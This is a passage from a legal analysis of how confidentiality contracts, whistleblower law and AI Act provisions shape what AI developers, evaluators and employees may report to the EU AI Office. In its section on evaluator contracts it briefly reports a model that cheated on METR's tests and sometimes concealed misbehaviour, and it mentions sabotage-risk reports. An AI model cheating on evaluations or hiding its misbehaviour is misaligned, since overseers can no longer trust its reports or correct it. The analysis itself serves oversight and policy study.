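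The notice clause conflicts with the reporting deadline. The five days for reporting end on the following Monday. Even if the developer notifies the customer as soon as it reads the logs, the ten business days of notice end on a Wednesday, nine days after the deadline. Notice clauses give the other party time to propose redactions or oppose the disclosure in court. That makes sense for an American subpoena, which a judge can narrow or cancel, but less sense here because the customer has no obvious procedure for blocking a report that Article 55 requires.

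The developer might argue that the dates are compatible because the Act only requires a report "without undue delay", and the five-day limit comes from the Code. A court might accept a few extra days on this basis, but the developer would still have to break either the contract or its commitment under the Code. The argument also has limits, because if companies could decide by contract how much delay the Act allows, they could agree on six months' notice. The Code does allow late reports in "exceptional circumstances", but a standard clause that the developer itself accepted would hardly qualify.

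The developer should tell the customer on the Wednesday and ask it to waive the rest of the notice period. By Monday the developer can report what it knows from its own records and from news coverage, along with its response to the attack. Details from the customer's logs could follow in a later update. The Code lets a signatory record that it does not "yet have" some of the required information. That wording does not cover facts the developer has but has promised not to share, so an honest developer would state in the report that it left them out because of a contract.

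Now suppose the agent copied some files but did no damage, so only the Code clearly requires a report. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive could help the developer, because breaking into a network is illegal and reporting it plausibly protects the general public interest. If Article 5 applies, a court should dismiss a trade secret claim. The contract claim would remain unless the court decided that enforcing the promise would offend public policy. That decision is hard to predict, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to get the customer's consent before reporting.

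### The same clauses before any harm

Suppose instead that the logs show that one of the customer's users got the model to give detailed instructions for making a pathogen, but nobody has acted on them. As the previous section explained, the Act requires the developer to assess and reduce this risk, but not to tell the AI Office about it unprompted. No legal duty therefore overrides the absolute clause, and the compelled-disclosure clause does not apply. Article 5 helps less here than with the stolen files, because recital 20 links it to cases where a disclosure reveals "directly relevant misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", and the user may have been a curious student.

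If the logs materially undermine a signatory's case that its model is safe enough, the signatory must update its Model Report, which it has promised the AI Office not to redact for commercial reasons. But it has also promised the customer not to disclose the logs.

The developer can often avoid the conflict by reproducing the fault. It could test the same model on its own systems, confirm that the safeguards fail and report the result as its own, without mentioning the customer or the user. Independent discovery of information is lawful under the directive, but a test designed from the customer's logs is not entirely independent. If the contract allows the developer to use the logs only for technical support, for example, using them to plan a safety test might breach it. The directive also protects such limits on use where the information is a trade secret. Timing is less of a problem, because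 the Code sets no fixed number of days for completing the update. The developer can ask for consent while it runs the test.

### When the Commission asks

The answer is different when the Commission makes a formal request, which can cover customer logs if they help to show whether the developer tracked an incident or dealt with a risk. The customer might object that the request is broader than necessary, but the developer would have to raise that objection because the Commission sends the request to the developer. The developer would also risk a fine if its response was incomplete.

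The requests of August 2026 are headed "Simple request for information". A customer might therefore argue that the developer was free to refuse, so it disclosed its logs voluntarily and the compelled-disclosure clause doesn't apply. The developer can reply by pointing to the legal basis stated in the letter.

The Commission's deadline may be shorter than the contract's notice period. The developer can ask for more time, but if the Commission refuses, the legal deadline overrides the notice period. Article 91 allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it sends a request. The developer can then warn customers that a request may be coming, but this is a bad time to hand over their logs because the Office has not yet required anything. A developer that wants to cooperate may therefore prefer a formal request, which gives it a defence against claims by its customers.

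### Contracts before foreign courts

Most leading developers are American, and many of their contracts probably specify the law of an American state. The Trade Secrets Directive leaves the choice of law to other EU rules, which for contracts means mainly the Rome I Regulation of 2008. Article 9 of that regulation lets a court apply its own country's overriding mandatory provisions whatever law the parties have chosen. These are rules that a country regards as crucial for protecting its public interests. A court in Paris or Dublin would probably include the duty to report serious incidents among them, since it protects public health and safety.

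A California court would apply its own law, not Rome I, to decide whether the EU duty excuses the developer's breach. The duty might well excuse it, because the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, recognises that a foreign regulation or order can make it impracticable to keep a promise. The excuse is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the problem. The AI Act has been public since 2024, so a developer that promised unqualified secrecy in 2026 would have to explain why it did not include an exception.

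A formal request from the Commission would make the defence easier, because the developer could show the court a letter that set a deadline and warned of fines. If the developer had filed an incident report instead, it would have to persuade an American judge that it had read Article 55 correctly. If only the Code required the disclosure, the developer could not point to a foreign law that compelled it.

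The customer might also ask the American court to forbid the disclosure before it happens. If the court agreed, the developer could be held in contempt for reporting or fined in Europe for not reporting. Arbitration creates a similar problem, because an EU court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its public policy, but the customer might still collect from the developer's assets in the United States. A compelled-disclosure clause that expressly covers EU law would avoid most of these disputes, because the customer would have agreed to the disclosure in advance.

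### Information the developer never receives

A contract can also limit what the developer knows. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. If the logistics company had such terms, the developer might never have learned that its model was involved in the attack. The Code requires signatories to report "to the best of their knowledge", so a developer doesn't have to report involvement it doesn't know about.

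Suppliers can leave similar gaps. If a company that sells training data refuses to say where it got the data, the developer can tell the AI Office only that it does not know. A formal request does not solve this, because Article 91 lets the Commission question the model's provider but not the provider's customers or suppliers. By evaluating the model under Article 92, the Commission might learn that it can carry out an attack, but not that a particular customer's agent did so last month.

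The police may have more success, because the attack on the warehouse was probably a crime and they could seek the logs from the logistics company directly. The Act's confidentiality rule does not prevent this, since Article 78 says the rule does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law.

Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced in the online edition Springlex (2024), requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. A contract that made tracking impossible for a whole class of high-risk customers would be hard to reconcile with that duty. But the Act does not list the records a developer must keep, and customers have legitimate reasons to limit retention, including the risk of theft. A developer might satisfy both sides by storing only security alerts, or by requiring the customer to report suspected incidents itself. The Code encourages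 agreements with business customers to share risk information, but it leaves the terms to the companies.

### Legal privilege

A developer may have grounds other than a contract for withholding information, such as legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer. Neither Article 91 nor the Code mentions privilege, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still applies. Gauci cites the Court of Justice's judgment in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (C-694/20), which protects lawyers' communications with their clients under Article 7 of the Charter. The case concerned a statutory duty to report tax arrangements, so privilege can limit even a mandatory reporting rule.

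It is uncertain how far communications between lawyers and clients are protected in AI investigations. In competition cases, the EU courts protect communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, if the communications concern the client's rights of defence. They do not protect advice from a company's own lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* in 2010. If the same rules apply under the AI Act, an American developer could not withhold a memo from its in-house lawyers, and perhaps not one from an outside American law firm either.

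Privilege covers communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. Engineers who discover that a safeguard failed cannot make their test logs privileged by emailing them to a lawyer. A written analysis the lawyer commissioned is harder to classify. American developers also have reason to be cautious about sharing privileged documents, because most American courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives one to a regulator can no longer withhold it from people who sue the company.

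### Self-incrimination

A developer might also refuse to answer because the answer could prove that it broke the law. The right not to incriminate oneself is narrower for companies than for individuals. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if these helped to prove an infringement, but could not make it admit the infringement.

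If this rule applied to Article 91, the Commission could ask when staff first saw the warehouse logs, which safeguards were active and who decided to leave the model online. It could not ask the developer to confirm that it had negligently failed to reduce a systemic risk. The line between the two kinds of question is less clear under the Act than in competition law, because a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show that its methods are adequate, and admitting that they were not comes close to admitting a breach.

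Incident reports raise the same difficulty because the Code calls for an analysis of causes, including any failed safeguards. A developer can state that a filter did not block a request without accepting that the filter was legally inadequate, and *Orkem* gives it little reason to leave out that fact. It can dispute the legal consequences later. The Commission's procedural rules of August 2026, as presented in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allow the company to submit written observations on preliminary findings before any fine.

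Individual employees have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court accepted that a person may remain silent if the answers could establish their own liability for a punitive penalty. The fines for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models fall on companies, so this right should rarely prevent a company from producing its records.

### Personal data

Logs often contain names, email addresses and private messages. EU law on data protection and the confidentiality of communications continues to apply under Article 2(7) of the Act (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation linked to Georgetown University). A developer can't ignore these rules just because the AI Office wants a report, but they seldom justify reporting nothing.

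The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets a company process personal data when necessary to comply with a legal obligation. That would cover an incident report under Article 55 of the Act or an answer to a formal request. A report required only by the Code needs a different basis, most likely the company's or the public's legitimate interest in preventing harm, which the company would have to weigh against the rights of the people whose data is involved.

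Either way, the developer should send no more personal data than the report needs. Under the Code, a signatory is asked to say who suffered harm but can name a group rather than individuals, so "pharmacists at three hospitals" may be enough for a first report. The Code's redaction rule for incident reports allows for data protection law, and although its rule for Model Reports does not, a voluntary code cannot authorise a breach of the GDPR. If a sample of test data includes a real patient's medical history, the developer should remove any details that identify the patient.

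### The case for keeping the promise

The best argument for honouring confidentiality contracts is that regulators benefit from them too. Customers share their logs because they trust developers to protect them. If they believe that any log may be passed to the AI Office, some will insist on terms that prevent the developer from keeping records. Others may run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, where no developer can monitor its use. The AI Office would then gain a few reports but lose information that might have led to many more. The Trade Secrets Directive gives this argument some support, since its third recital describes trade secrets as important for protecting the exchange of knowledge between companies.

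This concern is most serious for near misses and early warning signs. A warehouse full of ruined medicines will probably attract attention whatever the contract says, but perhaps nobody else will notice a strange pattern in a customer's logs. A customer that fears the consequences can stop sending the logs.

The argument is much weaker for disclosures that the law requires. Customers can read the AI Act before they sign, so a report under Article 55 does not break a promise they could reasonably have relied on. They have more reason to distrust a developer that discloses unpredictably than one whose contract lists the exceptions. The AI Office also has to protect what it receives. Recital 167 of the Act links the confidentiality duty to "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, and the Trade Secrets Directive does not release public authorities from their confidentiality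 duties when they lawfully receive a secret. If fear of losing customers excused silence, companies could use private contracts to opt out of almost any reporting law.

The argument is stronger for disclosures made only under the Code. The customer may never have agreed to them, and the developer chose to make the AI Office a promise it could not keep without the customer's help. It would be unfair to make the customer bear the consequences. The developer should have asked for permission when it negotiated the contract, before either side knew whether there would be anything embarrassing to report.

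## Can outside evaluators and employees report what they have promised to keep secret?

The AI Office may depend on a developer's engineers, or on the outside evaluators who test its models, to learn about a risk that the developer has not reported. The AI Act requires the developer to report, not the engineers or evaluators, and most of them have promised secrecy. If a customer sues the developer over a report, the developer can argue that the law required it. Engineers and evaluators don't have that defence, so they need a law or contract term that permits the disclosure. Since August 2026, EU law has permitted it if they reasonably believe that the developer is breaking the AI Act. It is much less clear whether they may disclose a danger when the developer is not breaking the law.

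Evaluators sometimes know about a risk before the developer does. Under the Code, a signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, "zero-data retention", which the company offers where needed. If an evaluator working on these terms finds that a model will help to plan an attack, the developer may not know until the evaluator tells it. Employees, by contrast, can see how managers responded to a bad result.

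### What the Code gives evaluators

Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it. The signatory can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to protect any commercial secrets they receive but does not specify whether they may share them with the AI Office, so a contract could allow or forbid such sharing and still meet the requirement.

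Measure 3.5 from Samwald and colleagues offers better protection, but only to evaluators who test a model after its release. It requires signatories to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically, such as by suing evaluators or closing their accounts, for their tests or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats.

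They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer cannot delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

Thirty business days is about six weeks, which seems reasonable for repairing a fault. But the limit does not clearly apply to tests before release, when a warning could still change the developer's decision. It also covers publication, not confidential reports to a regulator. An evaluator might argue that if it may publish its findings after six weeks, it may report them to the AI Office immediately. The developer could reply that the evaluator has to follow the procedure set out in the Code.

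Measure 7.3(1)(g) does let evaluators write to the AI Office directly, but only if the signatory chooses this route, and only about the conditions of the test, not the findings. The signatory must either describe in its Model Report the access and resources it gave its evaluators, or arrange for them to send that description to the Office when it submits the report. An evaluator could then explain that it had only a week and could not read the model's intermediate reasoning, which would help the Office judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

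No provision of the Code lets an evaluator send its findings to the AI Office over the developer's objection. Measure 9.1 comes closest, since it requires signatories to make it easier for users, business customers and "other third parties" to report serious incidents. But a signatory can satisfy this requirement by telling them about its own reporting channel instead of the Office's. A worrying test result is also not a serious incident if nobody has come to harm.

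The Code's definition of independence may limit what a developer can put in its contract with an evaluator. An independent evaluator must be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards". A contract that let the developer rewrite the conclusions would clearly fail this test. A right to approve publication is harder to classify, because the evaluator can reach its own conclusions but may be unable to publish them.

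The Commission can avoid these contracts by appointing its own experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the Act. Those experts would report to the Commission.

### The contracts evaluators sign

OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. Under these terms, an evaluator may use its work for research and non-commercial publication, but it needs OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure". OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using those models, so the evaluator's promise of confidentiality covers its own findings.

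Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and OpenAI disagrees that the result is serious. Under the published contract excerpts, the evaluator could not send the result to the AI Office without approval. One excerpt permits disclosures "required by law or court order", but no law requires the evaluator to disclose this result. The Commission could not require it through a formal request either, because Article 91 applies to the provider. The full contracts may contain other exceptions.

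The restrictions loosen once OpenAI releases the model. The same excerpt exempts results obtained from the publicly available version, as well as approved publications. It also exempts most other information after two years, but not trade secrets.

METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, describes how these terms worked in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards, access to its intermediate reasoning and information about internal incidents. In exchange, METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check the report for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk.

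METR says it changed no conclusion or tone as a result. The published report is unflattering in places, describing a model that cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup, and that sometimes concealed misbehaviour. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. One approved report cannot show what OpenAI would do with a finding that threatened a release. METR worked under the same approval terms when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

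METR obtained more independence in a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the final report, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication. They did keep two other ways to control it:

- A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
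- A company could withdraw silently before it approved any of its non-public information for the report. Readers would not have learned that it had taken part.

METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. This is probably the harder problem to solve by contract, because METR depends on developers' willingness to give it access again. It hardly depends on their money, since it takes no payment from them for such assessments and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

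OpenAI had the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report even after the pilot, so the pilot's better terms had not become standard. METR is also unusually open about its contracts. OpenAI says other testing organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular, published findings after it had reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy.

Government evaluators also keep some information secret. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in 2024 that it would publish only selected results and would withhold proprietary or security-sensitive information.

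### Evaluators who check redactions

An evaluator who cannot publish confidential information can still tell readers whether the omission matters. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model secretly undermines the work people give it. It found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) also received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the redactions in its review.

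METR seems to have remained critical after reading secret material. In another report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic shared additional non-public material with METR, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

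A list of what a developer removed is more informative than a general assurance. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato replied to a reader on the discussion site LessWrong that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust him on that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

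These statements could help the AI Office even though they are written for the public. If METR reports that a company removed an important passage, the Office will know the passage exists and can demand it under Article 91.

Outside evaluators cannot report on what their investigation excluded from the start. In August 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack.

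### From exit agreements to legal protection

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

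In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements also discouraged staff from contacting regulators, which is more serious than forbidding criticism.

In an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Since then, the AI Act has regulated more of those risks, and both the EU and California have changed what workers may report.

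The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It covers current and former employees, job applicants, freelancers and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. They can report to an authority without telling the employer first. Article 21 protects them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. It also treats disclosing a trade secret in this way as lawful. An employer cannot remove these rights by contract, and if it dismisses a whistleblower, it must prove it had a legitimate reason.

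Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, workers were protected only if their report also involved a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

The directive may also help evaluators' staff. OpenAI's published terms call the evaluator a "Supplier", and a researcher who works for a supplier can qualify as a whistleblower. The evaluation organisation cannot make a protected report itself, because the directive defines a reporting person as an individual, but the directive protects it from retaliation if one of its staff makes a report.

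The directive's main weakness is its limited geographical reach. Member states carry it out through their own laws, but most leading developers employ most of their researchers in the United States. An engineer in Paris could challenge a dismissal under French law, but a California court would have little reason to apply that law to a dismissal in San Francisco.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who report one. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal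 reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

California's law protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out outside evaluators and most other staff. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to the EU's AI Office. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has a similar limit, since its immunity for whistleblowers covers confidential reports to American officials and lawyers. An American safety researcher might therefore have a right to warn California's attorney general about a model but not to warn the AI Office.

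### A danger that breaks no law

In the earlier example, a developer's test in March shows that its next model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The Act requires the developer to reduce this danger but not to report it unprompted. The table shows whether the law probably protects an employee who reports the result to an authority. The EU column assumes that the employee works in the EU and tells the AI Office. The California column assumes that the employee has a safety role in California and tells the attorney general.

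| What the developer does with the result | EU Whistleblower Directive | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and prepares to release the model | Protects the employee | Protects the employee if the danger is catastrophic |
| Adds a filter that the employee reasonably considers inadequate | Probably protects the employee | Protects the employee if the remaining danger is catastrophic |
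| Reduces the risk adequately but keeps the result private | Probably does not protect the employee | Probably does not protect the employee |
| Leaves the result out of its Model Report | Protects the employee if the omission suggests a breach of the Act | Protects the employee if the danger is catastrophic or the developer also broke SB 53 |

Under the directive, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that a breach has happened or is very likely to happen. An engineer who reasonably believes a filter is too weak can therefore report it before the release, even if the AI Office later decides that the filter was adequate.

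Someone who believes the developer has obeyed the law is in a worse position. The directive counts conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of EU rules as a breach, so an employee could argue that hiding a dangerous result defeats the purpose of the AI Act. This argument is plausible if the developer structured its work to avoid creating records, but weaker if it merely stayed silent, because the legislators required other providers to report risks without being asked and did not require that here.

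Measure 8.3 of the Code, on a company's "risk culture", covers this case more clearly. One sign of a healthy culture is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The information need not reveal a breach. The measure counts legal action as retaliation and covers anyone who learned the information through work "performed for the Signatory", which could include a paid evaluator.

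However, this is one of seven examples of a healthy culture, not a separate commitment. A signatory could dismiss a whistleblower and argue that its culture was sound in other respects. The Code also gives the employee no right to sue. The example would mainly help by giving the Commission a reason to question the company, or by giving a court some evidence of what the company had accepted as good practice.

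### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office launched an online reporting tool in November 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, which should include evaluators as well as staff. They can stay anonymous while submitting documents in any EU language and answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Follow-up questions matter because a first report will often omit something the Office needs. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must give their names and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

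The whistleblower tool may accept reports that the directive does not protect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the tool as covering "harmful practices or suspected infringements". An employee could reasonably conclude that a dangerous but lawful practice qualifies, and submit a report that is useful to the Office but gives the employee no protection against dismissal. The employee would then have to rely mainly on anonymity, which offers little protection if only a few people knew about the practice.

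The Office should provide feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim. An employee who reports the pathogen result in March might not hear back until June, when the developer plans to release the model. The Office may also give feedback without having acted on the report.

The directive protects someone who goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action within that period. An employee can go public sooner if the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest, or if a report to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little. A dangerous model a week from release might well count as an imminent danger, but the employee would have to make that judgement alone and defend it in court.

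### The fear of leaks

Developers have good reason to worry about what evaluators and employees disclose. A person who can read a model's intermediate reasoning, or use a version without safeguards, may learn things that would help a rival or an attacker. METR, an evaluator, considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check evaluators' reports for sensitive intellectual property. If evaluators could disclose anything they learned, developers would probably show them less.

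Evaluators can also lose information by accident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, code names for unreleased models and limits on what staff may say about developers. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

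These concerns are much stronger against publication than against a report to the AI Office, as with developers' own disclosures. A whistleblower is also allowed to disclose only what seems necessary to reveal the breach. In the pathogen case, that would probably mean the test result and managers' emails about it, without the model's weights or the dangerous instructions. The remaining risk is smaller than the risk from an employee who sees no safe way to reach a regulator and gives the documents to a journalist.

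Protected reporting also has drawbacks. An employee may know about a failed test but not about the safeguard that another team added afterwards, and the AI Office would need time to find this out. A developer that fears such reports might also let fewer of its staff see safety results, which would make problems harder to find inside the company. METR already restricts information in this way to prevent leaks, so a developer could plausibly do the same and give security as the reason.

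## Who can see the information once the AI Office has it?

Scientific experts, national authorities and foreign regulators can receive parts of a Model Report in confidence, and anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a copy. Suppose the developer in the pathogen example submits a report in June that contains a summary of a more efficient architecture, the score from the March test, sample answers from that test, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. If disclosed, the architecture would help a rival and the sample answers could help an attacker, but the score and the reasons would mostly embarrass the company.

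### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings, classified information, and public and national security. The architecture summary is probably a trade secret, and the sample answers raise a security concern. The bad score is less obviously covered, though the company could call it confidential business information.

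The AI Office's duty of confidentiality began on 2 August 2025, according to the consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change that date. The Office therefore owed companies confidentiality for a year before it could fine them.

The protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing wrongdoing. Read narrowly, this exception only preserves a whistleblower's defence, but a broader reading might let the Commission itself reveal a secret to protect a legitimate interest such as public safety. Article 78(4) is a firmer basis for warnings because it preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The Office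 could probably warn other developers that a type of safeguard fails against questions about pathogens, without describing the architecture.

Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. The necessity limit applies to requests, so it does little to protect a signatory that submits its Model Report unprompted. The Office also has good reasons to keep the report for years, because it needs earlier reports to judge later ones and may use them as evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for enforcement against model providers, allows fines up to five years after a breach. Investigative steps can extend that to ten years, or longer if there is a court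 case.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also personally bars EU officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. An official who joins a rival developer may use the general expertise gained at the Office but may not pass on a confidential model architecture they learned about there.

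### Scientific experts

The AI Office can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Few of them would see a company's documents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a panel member leading a task can ask the Office to obtain information from a provider only if at least a third of the panel agrees. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves the request and the Commission obtains the information, only the lead member and the contributors to the task (normally two) may read it, for a limited time. The lead member must first describe how they will keep it secure, and the Office can refuse access if it foresees a leak.

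This procedure covers information that the Commission requests for the panel, not a Model Report that the Office already has. The Office could presumably show the report to experts who need it for a task, since the panel's general secrecy rules would still apply. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss those who break it. They may not work for a provider during their two-year term, but these rules don't stop them from joining one afterwards. Their duty under Article 339 continues, although a breach would be hard to detect if an expert merely steered a new employer towards a better design.

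Before the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must check their security arrangements and consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. That could be awkward for evaluators such as METR, which work under such contracts. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence, but it cannot veto the appointment.

### National and foreign authorities

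Suppose a German authority is investigating a recruitment tool built on the developer's model but cannot finish without more information about the model. *Article 75 Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems and Mutual Assistance* allows it to send the AI Office a reasoned request if it has made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The Office might pass on tests for bias, but it would have no obvious reason to include the pathogen result. Such requests will probably be rare until the main rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027.

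Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can then request documents held by the German authority if they need them for their work. An equality body might therefore receive the tests for bias too. Article 78 would also bind that body, but each additional copy would have to be protected.

The July 2026 amendments also made the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If outside experts help monitor those systems, the Office must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities. This duty covers information about the systems, not the Model Report, though the same test result could appear in both.

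Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if the two sides have agreed arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The developer does not have to consent. The arrangements would presumably have to address the other country's laws on public access to government records. It is doubtful whether Britain's AI Security Institute counts as a "regulatory authority", since it tests models by agreement and does not enforce rules. The Commission might therefore need the developer's permission to compare results with the institute, even though it is the foreign body that knows the model best.

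### When the Commission investigates a rival

A rival's lawyers could read the report if the Commission used it as evidence against their client. Once the Commission has sent a company preliminary findings, the company may ask to see the file to defend itself. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it has named in advance can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' confidential and internal documents. They may not share what they read with the company, and may use it only in these proceedings and related ones.

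The technical experts are probably the weak point. An expert who takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The rules do not forbid the job, and the expert may still remember the architecture. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outsiders if disclosure would harm its owner more than it would help the defence.

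In such proceedings, the Commission can require a company to identify the confidential passages in its documents, explain why they are confidential, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the company fails to comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but must wait at least another week before the information is disclosed, which gives the company a short time to go to court.

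This partly answers Gauci's complaint that the Act has no procedure for resolving disputes about secrecy. But the procedure covers only information obtained for formal proceedings, so it does not clearly apply to a Model Report submitted months earlier. The rules also treat those who "voluntarily supplied" documents for the proceedings as having agreed to this kind of access. A signatory could argue that it gave the Office its report for ordinary supervision and never agreed to let a rival's experts read it.

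### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents and companies a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions, including documents they received from others. Applicants don't have to give a reason. A journalist or a competitor with a registered office in the EU could therefore ask for the Model Report.

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, two of the grounds listed in Better Regulation's *Article 4 Exceptions*. No competing public interest can override these grounds. The courts also review such refusals lightly. Statewatch's *Case Law Summary* quotes a judgment that limits the courts to checking matters such as procedure, factual accuracy and whether the institution made a manifest error.

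Other exceptions protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, and the purpose of inspections and investigations. These exceptions do not apply if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". The institution must consult the company that wrote the document unless it is clear whether the document should be released, as the passages quoted by Britain's Information Rights Tribunal show. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest.

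### The medicine cases

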